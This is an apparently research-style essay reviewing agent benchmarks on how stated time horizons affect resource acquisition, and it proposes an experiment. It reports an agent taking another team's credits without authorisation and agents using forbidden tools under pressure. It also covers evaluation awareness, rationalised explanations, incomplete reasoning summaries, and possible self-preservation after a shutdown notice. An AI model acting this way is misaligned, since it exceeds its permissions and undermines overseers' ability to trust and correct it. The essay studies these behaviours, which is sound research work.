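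Some tasks contain deadlines, and the cloud-credit task shows that a deadline can have the opposite of the expected effect. In one version, the team had no credits left and its cloud services would be slowed in six hours, but an official request for more credits would take 72 hours. After cutting its own services to the safe minimum, the agent was still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

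A short deadline makes this shortcut more attractive, because the permitted alternative arrives too late and the shortcut works at once. If the agent had four days, it could wait for the official request. A longer deadline might therefore reduce unauthorised acquisition, even though it makes the five-step tool more worthwhile. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list the short horizons of their tasks as a limitation and recommend longer ones for future work.

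### Harvesting from a stock that regrows

The potato test in *BioBlue* is closer to an investment, because potatoes left in the ground produce more later. If P is the current stock and h the harvest, the stock at the next step is

$$P_{\text{next}} = \min\left(20,\ (P - h + 1)^{1.1}\right)$$

With a stock of 10, an agent can harvest just under 3 potatoes per step indefinitely. If it harvests nothing for two steps, the stock grows to almost 20, which supports nearly 6 per step. By waiting, the agent gives up about 6 potatoes and then gains about 3 more per step, so the break-even horizon is about four steps, far shorter than a 100-step run.

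Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs each. Haiku tended to harvest too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock reach its maximum and then harvest too little. In one run it was still repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 at the end, although the stock could have supplied 5 at every step. On the last step it took 2 of the 20 potatoes available. The prompt never gave the length of the run, so leaving the rest was reasonable, though an agent that knew the run was ending should have taken far more.

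A model that isn't told the length won't necessarily assume a long future. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents without this information acted as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, and that the behaviour depended heavily on the model. Two models in the potato test could therefore have assumed different horizons from the same prompt.

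In another *BioBlue* test, the model had to keep two bodily quantities near their targets by choosing how much to consume for each. It often did this well at first, in some runs for dozens of steps, but then began to increase one quantity without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 units almost every time it consumed and finished nearly 11,000 units above a target of 100. Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to control.

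No planning horizon could justify this behavior, because each unit consumed earned 1 point but brought an immediate 10-point penalty once the quantity was more than 10 above its target. An experimenter who counted only consumption could still mistake it for an agent with a long horizon building up resources. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that the model increasingly copied its own earlier actions. They give examples of such failures but no overall rates, so the results show that such drift can happen but not how common it is.

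GovSim adds other agents that can use up the stock. Its usual version lasts 12 rounds. *Theory of Scene* extends the game to 120 rounds and tells the players when it will end. Its method for coordinating the agents kept the fishery going for all 120 rounds, but half of its runs had ended by round 12 in a pasture scenario and by round 28 in a pollution scenario.

These collapses came from a single round in which the agents divided all of the resource instead of, as they normally did, the half they could use sustainably. If the same mistake happened in the last round of a 12-round game, it would look exactly like the best final move. A jump in harvest at the end is therefore better evidence of planning if its timing shifts when the experimenter changes the number of rounds.

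### Investing in a company

*YC-Bench* gives an agent more ways to invest by having it run a simulated company. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees and earns money by completing contracts. Each success builds trust with the client, which reduces the work needed for that client's later contracts by up to half. Building significant trust takes about five contracts, so the investment can easily pay off within a year.

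The best models made that investment by concentrating on one or two clients early, and they had pulled ahead after about 60 days. Models that spread their work across many clients never built enough trust to reduce that work much. Only three of the 12 models averaged more than $1 million at the end, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million.

In theory, an agent with a known deadline should stop building trust some time before the end. *YC-Bench* can't test this, because the system prompt gives no end date. The agent sees the current date and an estimate of how long its money will last, which warns it of bankruptcy but not of the end of the simulation. Opus kept considering trust when choosing contracts for the rest of the run, and the prompt gave it no reason to stop. The prompt also instructs the agent to maximise both prestige and funds, so an agent that built prestige in the final week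 would be following instructions.

The number of steps in a simulated year also varies. An agent in *YC-Bench* can take any number of actions before advancing the clock. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where the agent runs a vending machine, every action moves time forward, so checking the stock or researching a supplier leaves less time for an investment to pay off.

The agents in *CEO-Bench* knew the end date. They started with $1 million and no customers, and their score was the cash they held after 500 days. Advertising and product development cost money immediately but bring in revenue only later. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 in cash by day 30 and finished with $12.6 million.

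That run also contains some of the clearest evidence of an agent planning around an end date. On day 469, Fable wrote a program to forecast its cash in each remaining week under different assumptions about how many customers would leave. In the forecast, weekly spending on operations fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. This could also be a response to the deadline, but it came 80 days before the end, and a company can lose customers for other reasons. Each example comes from the best of only three runs.

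Final cash is a poor measure of how an agent responds to the time left. Chen and colleagues also tested a simple program that spent fixed amounts on development and advertising every day it had enough cash, even as the end approached. With the best of 24 combinations of settings, it finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. This shows that choosing the right customers and prices can affect final cash more than stopping investment on time.

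A better outcome measure is how much the agent spends on future earnings at each point in the run. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a simulation of company finance, comes close by counting fundraising actions at each time step. But the company survived to the end in only 16% of the models' trials. Average fundraising could therefore fall late in the run because companies had failed, even if the surviving agents raised money as often as before.

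Low investment doesn't prove that an agent has a short planning horizon either. *SidConArena* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which players should build up production early and convert it into points late. In a typical failure, the agent conserved resources and kept a balanced inventory. Each decision was defensible, but together they didn't form an investment plan. An agent that knew how many turns remained could still play this way if it hadn't worked out how its early choices would affect later ones.

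### Why a longer run is a different treatment

Lengthening a run from 12 rounds to 120 extends the agent's horizon, but it also gives the agent more chances to make a serious mistake. If half of the runs in GovSim's pasture scenario end by round 12, and the risk is the same in every round, that risk is about 5.6% per round, and only about one run in 1,000 would reach round 120. An agent could behave the same way in every round and still acquire much less per round in the longer version, because its resource had collapsed.

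Longer runs also offer more opportunities. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of collaboration between agents, compares runs of 10 and 30 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 77 tasks in the short runs and 262 in the long ones, slightly more than three times as many. OpenAI's o3 went from 15 to 80, apparently because the extra rounds let it recover from poor early coordination. A raw count of acquisitions would also rise with the number of rounds. Dividing by that number corrects for the extra opportunities but not for what the agent learns during the run.

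As a run gets longer, the model also has more text to process. He and colleagues tested this effect separately by changing how many recent turns the agent could see while keeping the simulated year the same. With 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123%, while GPT-5.4 completed over 60% fewer contracts in the same time. All four models tested ran the company less well once the history exceeded their best length, even though the horizon had not changed.

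*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in automated research, where several short sessions can outperform one long session with the same total token budget. In one long run, agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. An agent that did this in an acquisition experiment would appear not to seek resources.

The stock-trading study separates the time that has passed from the time that remains. Arike and colleagues told an agent managing an investment fund that its main goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and was then supposed to return to its main goal and sell the high-emission stocks. The money-making phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, but the scored phase that followed always lasted ten.

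Agents generally strayed further from the main goal after spending more steps making money, even though they had the same amount of time left after 2 steps as after 64. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched back to the main goal, even after 64 steps and roughly 90,000 tokens. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more reliable.

Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy more of the wrong ones. An experiment that counted only new acquisitions would miss most of this behaviour. To detect it, an experimenter must record what the agent holds as well as what it acquires, and include a point at which the resource stops being useful.

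When Arike and colleagues cleared the agents' history at the end of the money-making phase but left their stocks in place, the agents stopped straying further after longer phases. The effect seems to have come from the record of earlier trades rather than from the size or complexity of the portfolio. In another test, they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense sentences, and the more nonsense they used, the less reliably the agents returned to their goal. The agents may have been imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

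An agent that acquires more in a longer run may be repeating its earlier actions rather than planning further ahead. The stated horizon can also affect its behavior from the first step, before it has any earlier actions to repeat.

### The closest test so far

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that varied only the time a language-model agent expected to have and measured how much it invested in a resource. Two searches are too few to rule out such a study. *CoopShift* varied the prospect of future rounds in an extraction game and measured how much players took, but players couldn't use what they took to earn more later.

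*CEO-Bench* comes closest to varying the time horizon. Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents to maximise their cash over the shorter period, to see whether this changed their behaviour. No model finished with more than the $1 million it started with. The researchers conclude that most current models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal.

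The losses could also mean that the agents invested as if they had more time. An agent that attracted no customers and bought no advertising, research or development would have lost little beyond its fixed costs. Fable had fallen to $626,000 by day 30 of a successful 500-day run, but the same spending could easily be a mistake with only 20 days left to recover it. But poor pricing or too much server capacity would also lose money, and the final cash balance doesn't show which explanation is right.

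The agents' actions could show whether they plan around the deadline. Chen and colleagues have released the action records from all their experiments, so another researcher could compare spending during the first weeks of the 50-day and 500-day runs. At that stage, agents in both versions have had the same number of days to make mistakes and accumulate history, but they have very different amounts of time left. An agent that plans around the deadline should spend less on slow research projects in the short version and stop paying to attract customers sooner. With three 500-day runs per model, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

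## Other reasons a horizon prompt can change behaviour

An experimenter tells one group of agents that they have 12 steps and another that they have 40, offers both groups the five-step tool, and finds that the second group takes it more often. To conclude that agents acquire more when they plan further ahead, the experimenter must assume that the number in the prompt changed how long the agents expected to continue, that this expectation changed how far ahead they planned, and that their planning changed whether they took the tool. The experiment doesn't test these steps separately, because the experimenter controls only the prompt and observes only the choice.

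If one of these links fails, the experiment can miss a real effect of the horizon. The prompt can also change the choice without changing the agent's planning, so the experiment appears to show an effect that isn't there.

### When behaviour stays the same

If both groups take the tool about half the time, the agents may have ignored the stated horizon, as most models in Cook and colleagues' job-search study seemed to ignore the stated chance of ending. They may have disbelieved it because earlier limits had passed without effect. They may have lost track of how many steps remained, like the negotiating agents that knew only their total time. Or they may have known how many remained but been unable to work out what those steps were worth. The model that Kang tested, for instance, cooperated only when a planning procedure simulated later rounds for it.

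These failures have different implications. An agent that disbelieves a 12-step limit and expects 40 steps should take the tool in both groups. The results would then suggest that its horizon doesn't affect acquisition, though acquisition may depend entirely on it. An agent that can't plan 40 steps ahead under any instruction really is insensitive to the difference between 12 and 40 steps, though a more capable model might not be.

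The links can also hold in some runs and fail in others. Suppose each of the three links holds half the time, independently of the others, and the agent chooses at random whenever one fails. A change of horizon that would raise acceptance from 0% to 100% if all three links always held would then raise it only from about 44% to 56%. With 20 runs per group, the margin of error on that difference is about 31 percentage points, so the experiment would probably not detect the effect. It would need about 250 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

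Some designs would show no effect even if agents took the horizon into account. In a second, harder negotiation that Sehgal and colleagues tried, no agents reached a deal within 240 or 300 seconds, with or without a countdown, so the result does not show whether the countdown mattered to them. Horizons of 20 and 40 steps are both long enough for the five-step tool to produce a net gain, so a perfect planner would accept it in both cases.

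A null result is evidence that the horizon does not affect behaviour only if the agents believed the stated horizon, kept track of it and could plan that far ahead, and if the two horizons called for different choices.

### What a model infers from one changed number

A positive result is harder to interpret, because a model may infer other things from the stated horizon. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this with grocery prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper, varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal level, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They also asked the model for details the prompt had left out. When the price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired.

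These unstated changes may have distorted the results. In a survey of about 1,000 people, higher prices led to fewer purchases, but the simulated shoppers bought most often at moderate prices and less often when the products were cheap.

The model's guesses were reasonable for a shopper who happens to see a certain price, since prices in real shops tend to move together. They were wrong for an experiment that sets one price at random and holds everything else fixed. Gui and Toubia call the prompt ambiguous because it fits both situations, which have different correct answers.

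"You have 12 steps" is ambiguous in the same way. The experimenter means a limit chosen at random, but the model may infer the kind of job that usually has a 12-step limit, which is probably small, routine and not worth buying equipment for. It could refuse the tool for that reason, whether or not 12 steps are enough to recover the cost. An agent can inspect its files and tools, so it has less to infer than a simulated shopper, but it must still infer why the limit exists, who is waiting for the work and what will happen to it afterwards.

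*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls this problem "background-reconstruction confounding" and warns that filling in the missing details can introduce another distortion. Gui and Toubia saw this when they specified the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a much cruder rule than real shoppers follow. Telling an agent that its step limit is unrelated to the task's importance could likewise make it consider importance.

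Telling the models that the price was random reduced the prediction error for every model Gui and Toubia tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, those models were predicting the choices of a customer who didn't know about the experiment. An agent told how the experimenter had chosen its step limit would itself be the participant, and would have a good idea of what the experiment was about.

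The table gives examples of what horizon prompts might convey besides the time available.

| Sample prompt | What it may also convey | Possible effect on taking the five-step tool |
|---|---|---|
| "The client needs this in ten minutes." | Urgency | Less likely, because any detour looks like a delay |
| "You have 3,000 tokens left." | Scarcity or cost | Less likely if the agent economises, more likely if it tries to make up the shortage |
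| "You will run this project for the next six weeks." | Importance or trust | More likely, because the agent seems entitled to equip itself |
| "We will shut you down after step 12." | Threat | Either, depending on how the agent responds to pressure |
| "You have 12 steps. A tool costs 5 steps and raises output by 50%." | A test or textbook problem | Whatever the calculation recommends |
| "We are studying how well agents plan. You have 400 steps." | What the experimenter hopes to see | More likely |

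Urgency and importance are especially troublesome because an agent could respond only to these cues and still produce the pattern the theory predicts. Prompts with short horizons often suggest urgency, which tends to discourage investment, while prompts with long horizons often suggest importance, which tends to encourage it.

### Urgency and scarcity

The negotiation experiments suggest that urgency can have an effect of its own. The reminder to act with urgency outperformed the countdown most clearly with the longest deadline. An agent planning around the remaining time should have gained more from the countdown than from the reminder.

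Time pressure can also lead agents to break rules, which matters for experiments that count unauthorised acquisition. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a permitted tool and a forbidden one, and told them that either would complete the task. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agents then received up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, all using one of six types of pressure. On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before the messages began and in 46.9% by the end.

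| Type of pressure | Scenarios in which agents used the forbidden tool (%) |
|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0 |
| Shortage of computing resources | 48.2 |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2 |
| Time | 46.4 |
| Threats to the agent | 45.3 |
| Offers of influence and authority | 42.8 |

The average rate under time pressure falls in the middle of a narrow range, but it should stand out if the remaining time had a special effect. Different causes could produce similar rates, but the simplest explanation is that the agents responded to pressure in general. The averages hide some differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 15.9% of scenarios under time pressure, but in 7.2% when the messages offered influence. Even for this model, the rate was slightly higher under a shortage of resources, at 17.3%.

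The time messages also differed in many ways besides the deadline. As the deadline shrank from over six months to less than an hour, the messages described greater losses from delay, used stronger emergency language, mentioned closer monitoring, came from increasingly senior people and promised the agent more resources. Promising more resources would be particularly unhelpful in an acquisition experiment, because the prompt would change both the agent's deadline and its need to acquire anything.

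Each new message also gave the agent more turns and more experience of the permitted tool failing, which may explain some of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9%, regardless of what the messages said. The first and mildest message was followed by 23% of all forbidden tool calls, more than any later message. This could be because the agents most inclined to break the rule did so early, or because the arrival of a pressing message mattered more than the deadline it mentioned.

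A limit on steps or tokens adds scarcity. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) classes strict time limits and step budgets as scarcity, and a user's urgent appeals as social pressure. A single deadline can create both. In one of the paper's examples, flights are banned, but the agent can meet the user's request in time only by booking one. An agent may break the ban because it found no permitted way to finish, without having estimated the value of investing.

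Longer runs can increase rule-breaking too. In a preliminary test of travel planning, Jiang and Tang extended runs beyond 50 steps without giving the agents feedback, and the agents satisfied fewer of their constraints. Unauthorised acquisition could therefore rise in short runs because the permitted route takes too long, and in long runs because agents stop following the rules. Neither increase would show that the agents' planning horizon had changed.

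### Importance, trust and threat

An agent given a six-week project might acquire a second machine because it has enough time to benefit from it. It might also acquire the machine because it assumes that anyone who trusts it with six weeks of work has approved the expense. An experimenter who describes one assignment as lasting an hour and another as lasting six weeks can't separate these reasons by counting acquisitions alone.

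Results from *PropensityBench* suggest that an agent's standing could itself affect its behaviour. When messages offered agents growing authority over an organisation and access to its data, the agents used the forbidden tool far more often than they had before any messages. The extra turns may also explain part of that rise, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A shutdown notice can threaten an agent as well as shorten its horizon. The agent might respond by gathering resources that would keep it running, as the theory of self-preservation predicts. But the messages that threatened the agent with replacement or loss of resources had no more effect, on average, than those about a company's finances. So agents that acquire more after a shutdown notice may be reacting to pressure rather than trying to survive. The survival explanation would have more support if agents sought resources that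 could extend their run more often after a shutdown notice than after an equally alarming notice about something else.

### Recognising a test

An experimenter could avoid these associations by removing the client, the project and the threat, and stating only the number of steps and the effect of the tool. But the prompt then looks like an exam question. A capable model can calculate that it needs more than 15 steps and choose correctly, but it may not make that calculation in an ordinary task where nobody has listed the relevant numbers. The job-search experiment had a similar problem because many models immediately recognised the standard economic model behind it.

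Models can often tell tests from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of both. Given one randomly chosen record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three commercial families, the newest model did best. Models released since are probably better.

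These figures show what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice while working. The answers also depend on the question. GPT-5.4 almost never detected a test in records from two benchmarks of realistic work when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked where the same records came from.

A model that recognises a test may expect the run to end within minutes, even if the prompt mentions six weeks. The stated horizon would then have little effect on its believed horizon. Recognition could also change how the model behaves. Li and colleagues note that it may behave well because someone is assessing it, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

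Test awareness makes the comparison between short-horizon and long-horizon prompts unfair when one prompt looks more like a test than the other. For example, a bare limit of 12 steps may look more artificial than a detailed six-week assignment. If both prompts look equally artificial, test awareness need not bias the comparison, although the result may not carry over to real work.

Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations so that it expressed less awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then took more harmful actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating that they are in a test has little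 effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who showed that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

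### Giving the experimenter the expected answer

People taking part in a study may change their behaviour to match its hypothesis. This is called a demand effect, and researchers usually hide their hypothesis to avoid it. Language models may be particularly prone to it, since their training rewards them for following instructions and working out what users want. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models went along roughly 60–85% of the time when prompts explicitly pushed them towards a position. Gemini was the most compliant and Claude the least.

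Most horizon prompts are less direct, but they can still reveal their purpose. If an otherwise ordinary task begins with a prominent step limit and then offers a tool that uses up five steps, a model could easily guess that the experimenter is testing whether it considers the limit. The *CoopShift* prompt was more suggestive, because the version with a likely next round also included an instruction to maximise points over the long run.

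A demand effect could also produce a precise result. A model that guessed the experiment's purpose could calculate the break-even horizon, refuse the tool with 14 steps left and accept it with 16, just like an agent that planned this way without prompting. The two would differ only in tasks that gave no hint that the limit was of interest, and those tasks matter most for predicting what agents do in real work.

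### Whether there is a planning horizon to shift

All these explanations assume that a language-model agent has a planning horizon, which a prompt may or may not change. A sceptic could reply that it has none. The model chooses each action from the text in its context, and nobody has found a setting in the network that fixes how far ahead it plans. On this view, an agent may respond to a deadline in one task and to a tool's name in another, without a single horizon determining both choices.

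Much of the evidence so far supports the sceptic. The discount rates inferred from models' choices change with the method, the role and the story in the prompt. In the points game that Mikaelson and colleagues used, only one of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met their strictest standard, which required choices to change substantially and smoothly as the stakes rose. In almost half of the combinations, choices moved up and down irregularly.

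Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools in *PropensityBench* harmless-sounding names, without changing what the tools did or removing the warnings about them, OpenAI's o4-mini used them in 59.3% of scenarios instead of 15.8%. Calling the five-step tool "optional setup" instead of "a second machine" might therefore affect acceptance more than halving the number of steps left would.

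The reply is that an agent has a planning horizon if its choices follow a stable pattern, even if the horizon isn't a setting or a stored number. We call people patient on the same grounds, without locating patience in their brains.

Such a pattern would have to involve more than taking tools less often when time is short. For example, an agent might weigh everything in the next 20 steps equally and ignore everything after that. With 40 steps left, it should accept any tool with a break-even horizon below 20 steps and refuse the rest. With 12 steps left, the deadline is the tighter limit, so the cutoff should drop to 12 steps.

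| Tool | Break-even horizon | Choice with 12 steps left | Choice with 40 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 steps, triples output | 7.5 steps | Accept | Accept |
| Takes 5 steps, raises output by 50% | 15 steps | Refuse | Accept |
| Takes 10 steps, triples output | 15 steps | Refuse | Accept |
| Takes 10 steps, raises output by 50% | 30 steps | Refuse | Refuse |
| Takes 5 steps, raises output by 10% | 55 steps | Refuse | Refuse |

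The other explanations predict different choices. An agent that hurries under a short deadline would probably refuse the first tool with 12 steps left, even though the tool would still increase its total output. An agent that takes a long assignment as permission to acquire tools would accept the last tool with 40 steps left, even though that tool would reduce its output. A perfect planner would plan over all 40 steps and accept the fourth tool, which the agent in the table refuses because its horizon is only 20 steps.

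If the agent discounted the future gradually, the break-even horizon alone would not determine which tools it should accept. With a discount factor of 0.91 and no deadline, for example, it should accept the ten-step tool that triples output and refuse the five-step tool that raises it by 50%, although both have a break-even horizon of 15 steps. The pattern would still be stable, because one discount factor would account for both choices and predict others.

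Four further results would strengthen the case. The cutoff should stay roughly the same when the experimenter rewords the prompt or renames the tools. It should move by the right amount when the tool takes longer to acquire. A cutoff estimated in one task, such as converting files, should predict choices in another, such as running a shop. It should also predict them better than a simple rule such as "accept tools in long tasks".

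Ten similar choices across separate runs would be much better evidence of consistency than ten in one conversation, where the agent may be following its own first answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, and suggests that these effects differ between models, training releases and system prompts.

The sceptic may be only partly right. An agent might reliably plan 20 steps ahead in programming and five in trading. It would have no single planning horizon, but an experimenter could still change its horizon in each task and measure the effect. Existing results are strong evidence against a model having the same discount rate in every context. They provide much less evidence about whether its behaviour is stable within one type of work, especially for the newest agents, because nobody seems to have run the comparison needed to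 test this.

### What the agent writes about its deadline

The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish these explanations. It can show that the agent noticed the limit, associated it with something else, or took it as a general sign that time was short, as Gemini did in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. An agent that writes about an impatient client is probably responding to more than the number of steps.

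Many statements fit several explanations, though. "Only 12 steps left, so I'll skip the setup" could come from an agent that is planning, hurrying or trying to give the expected answer. A calculation is more informative. If the agent writes that the tool costs five units and would earn back only 3.5 in the remaining seven steps, it has used the limit as the theory requires, but it might have made its choice before writing the calculation.

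Agents' actions can also differ from their statements. Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, and on average the models correctly answered "no" over 99% of the time. Under pressure, the same models used those tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios.

Agents in *PropensityBench* often gave the pressure as their reason for using the forbidden tool, and Sehwag and colleagues take this as confirmation that the pressure influenced the agents' decisions. But Jiang and Tang argue that under pressure, an agent's explanations increasingly justify what it does and become less informative about how it decided. An agent that says it broke a rule because of its deadline may therefore just be giving the most acceptable excuse in the prompt.

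If a model doesn't mention being tested, that isn't conclusive evidence that it failed to recognise the test either. Heidari and colleagues found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished tests from ordinary conversations to some extent, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal was also almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. A deadline could similarly affect an agent that never refers to it. A model can also represent a deadline without consistently acting on it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a deadline in a model's activations, but about half the time the model still chose an investment that could not meet it.

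An experimenter may also see only a summary of an agent's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces showed clear awareness of a test, but only 2.6% of the summaries did. If summaries leave out remarks about deadlines at a similar rate, an experimenter who relies on them will underestimate how often agents consider the time they have left.

Where the deadline appears may also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that models' written reasoning acknowledged cues more openly when they came in a user's message than when they came in the result of a tool call. A countdown in each tool result could therefore influence an agent but be acknowledged less openly in its reasoning than a deadline in the original instructions.

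## A worked design for an acquisition experiment that varies the horizon

To separate planning from urgency and the other influences, an experiment needs a task in which the right choice depends on something that can vary independently of them. The break-even horizon works well because an experimenter can move it without changing the deadline. The following design is an illustration that nobody seems to have run, so its predictions come from the theory and its example results are invented.

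### The task and the second machine

An agent has to convert as many data files as it can before its run ends. Each step is one call to a conversion program, which converts two files. The agent can instead use its first five steps to set up a second machine, after which it converts three files per step. It converts ten fewer files during setup and then makes up one file per step, so it breaks even ten steps after setup, at a horizon of 15 steps.

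The folder contains 500 files, more than the agent can convert in any version of the experiment, so it always has useful work left. The agent also can't end the run early. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, added a setting with a fixed number of steps because some models submitted their results too early and others too late. Its step count excludes note-taking and checks of the current state. This design uses the same rule, so the agent can read the project notes and think without using up steps.

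The notes state the setup time, both speeds, and that anyone on the project may use the second machine. The agent loses the machine when the run ends. Putting these facts in the notes makes the prompt look less like an exam question, and with explicit permission, an agent that refuses the machine is unlikely to be obeying a rule. Every group should use the same harness, because Chen and colleagues found that switching to Claude Code or Codex made agents take far fewer turns per simulated day.

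The prompt gives a limit of 8, 12, 20 or 40 steps, and the setup takes 3, 5 or 10 steps, which makes 12 groups. The table shows how many files an agent converts in each group.

| Stated horizon | Without the machine | 3-step setup | 5-step setup | 10-step setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 16 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 steps | 24 | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| 20 steps | 40 | 51 | 45 | 30 |
| 40 steps | 80 | 111 | 105 | 90 |

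With the five-step setup, the break-even horizon is 15 steps, so the share of agents that take the machine should jump between horizons of 12 and 20 steps. With the three-step setup, the break-even horizon is 9 steps, and the jump should fall between 8 and 12. With the ten-step setup, it is 30 steps, and the jump should fall between 20 and 40. Adding horizons of 14 and 16 steps would locate the 15-step threshold more precisely, but the right choice at those horizons gains only one file, so a sensible agent might not care.

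Urgency or scarcity alone would not produce these shifts. A limit of 12 steps is equally tight whichever machine the agent is offered, so an agent that is only hurrying should treat the three-step and five-step setups alike. An agent that dislikes slow setups in general should take the slower machines less often at every horizon. In theory, though, lengthening the setup from three steps to five changes the right choice only at 12 steps, and lengthening it from five to ten does so only at 20.

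An agent could get every cell of the table right by refusing any machine whose setup takes more than a third of the run. To detect an agent that relies on this rule of thumb, the experimenter can offer a faster machine, which takes five steps to set up and then converts six files per step. In a 12-step run, that machine raises the total from 24 files to 42, but an agent following the rule would refuse it.

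The main outcome is whether the agent starts the setup within its first three steps. This gives every group the same number of opportunities.

### Separating the horizon from its wording

Five additional comparisons test explanations that the main table does not rule out. All except the comparison of endings use the five-step setup with three files per step.

| Comparison | Groups | What an agent planning around its remaining steps should do |
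|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 12 or 40 steps, with neutral or urgent wording | Refuse at 12 and accept at 40, whatever the wording |
| Kind of ending | A 12-step deadline, or a 1-in-12 chance of ending after each step | Refuse under the deadline and accept under the constant risk |
| Display | Remaining steps shown or hidden, with the machine available only from step 21 or step 29 of 40 | Accept at step 21 and refuse at step 29 |
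| Enforcement | A stated limit of 12 or 40 steps and an actual limit of 12 or 40 | Follow the stated limit at the start of its first run |
| Shutdown | The task or the agent ends after 12 or 40 steps | Make the same choice for both endings |

The urgent prompt mentions an impatient client but doesn't mention time. If it lowers acceptance under a 40-step limit about as much as cutting the limit to 12 does, urgency could explain most of the horizon's apparent effect. Sehgal and colleagues concluded from their negotiation experiments that urgent wording, a display of the remaining time and an instruction to track time are not interchangeable, so each needs its own group.

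In the comparison of endings, the machine takes ten steps to set up and then converts six files per step. With a fixed deadline of 12 steps, an agent that sets it up has two steps left to use it and converts 12 files, compared with 24 without the machine. If the run instead has a 1-in-12 chance of ending after each step, it still lasts 12 steps on average, and an agent without the machine still averages 24 files. An agent that starts the setup has a 42% chance of finishing it, and can then expect 12 more steps at six files each, or 72 files. A 42% chance of 72 files gives an average of about 30.

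Since 58% of the runs with a constant risk end before the machine is ready, an agent might refuse out of caution. The project notes can reduce this problem by explaining that many such runs take place and only their combined total counts.

Wording could also matter, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' games. One extra group should therefore get the 12-step deadline expressed as probabilities, with a 100% chance of continuing up to step 12 and no chance afterwards. To test whether agents respond to the size of the risk, another group should face a 1-in-6 chance of ending after each step. The machine would lower that group's average from 12 files to about 6, so its agents should refuse it.

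In the display comparison, the offer comes later because a countdown adds almost nothing at step 1, when the agent has just read the limit. The machine is worth having at step 21 of 40, when 20 steps remain, but not at step 29, when only 12 remain. An agent that takes "40 steps" as a sign of an important job would probably accept at both points. The countdown should contain only numbers, without the advice that Liu and colleagues included in their Budget Tracker. Another group sees the original limit repeated after each step, to separate the effect of the count from the effect of being reminded.

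Enforcement of the time limit needs its own comparison because a stated limit can change an agent's work even if the agent never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gave Claude Opus 5.5 either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Even so, the eight-hour runs scored 14.3 points higher on a 100-point scale.

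Opus had 12 test flights whether its time limit was 4 hours or 8. It typically made the last one after 51 minutes with the shorter limit and 79 minutes with the longer one, so it spread a fixed resource over more time. On most of the other tasks in this test, it stopped when too little time remained to make another change and fully check the result. This is close to a break-even calculation, though it concerns when to stop rather than whether to invest. GLM-5.3 didn't pace itself this way, working for about 1.6 hours and scoring the same whether its limit was 8 hours or 16. The machine experiment should therefore include several models, because a result for one may not hold for another.

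In the shutdown comparison, one group of agents is told that the project will close and they will move to other work, and another is told that the operators will shut them down. In both groups, the work stops at the same step and nobody takes over the machine. A third group gets news about the client's business that is as alarming as the shutdown notice. Agents can also spend five steps on a request to keep running, which the experimenter counts separately from acquiring the second machine. If only the shutdown notice increases these requests, general alarm is a less likely explanation.

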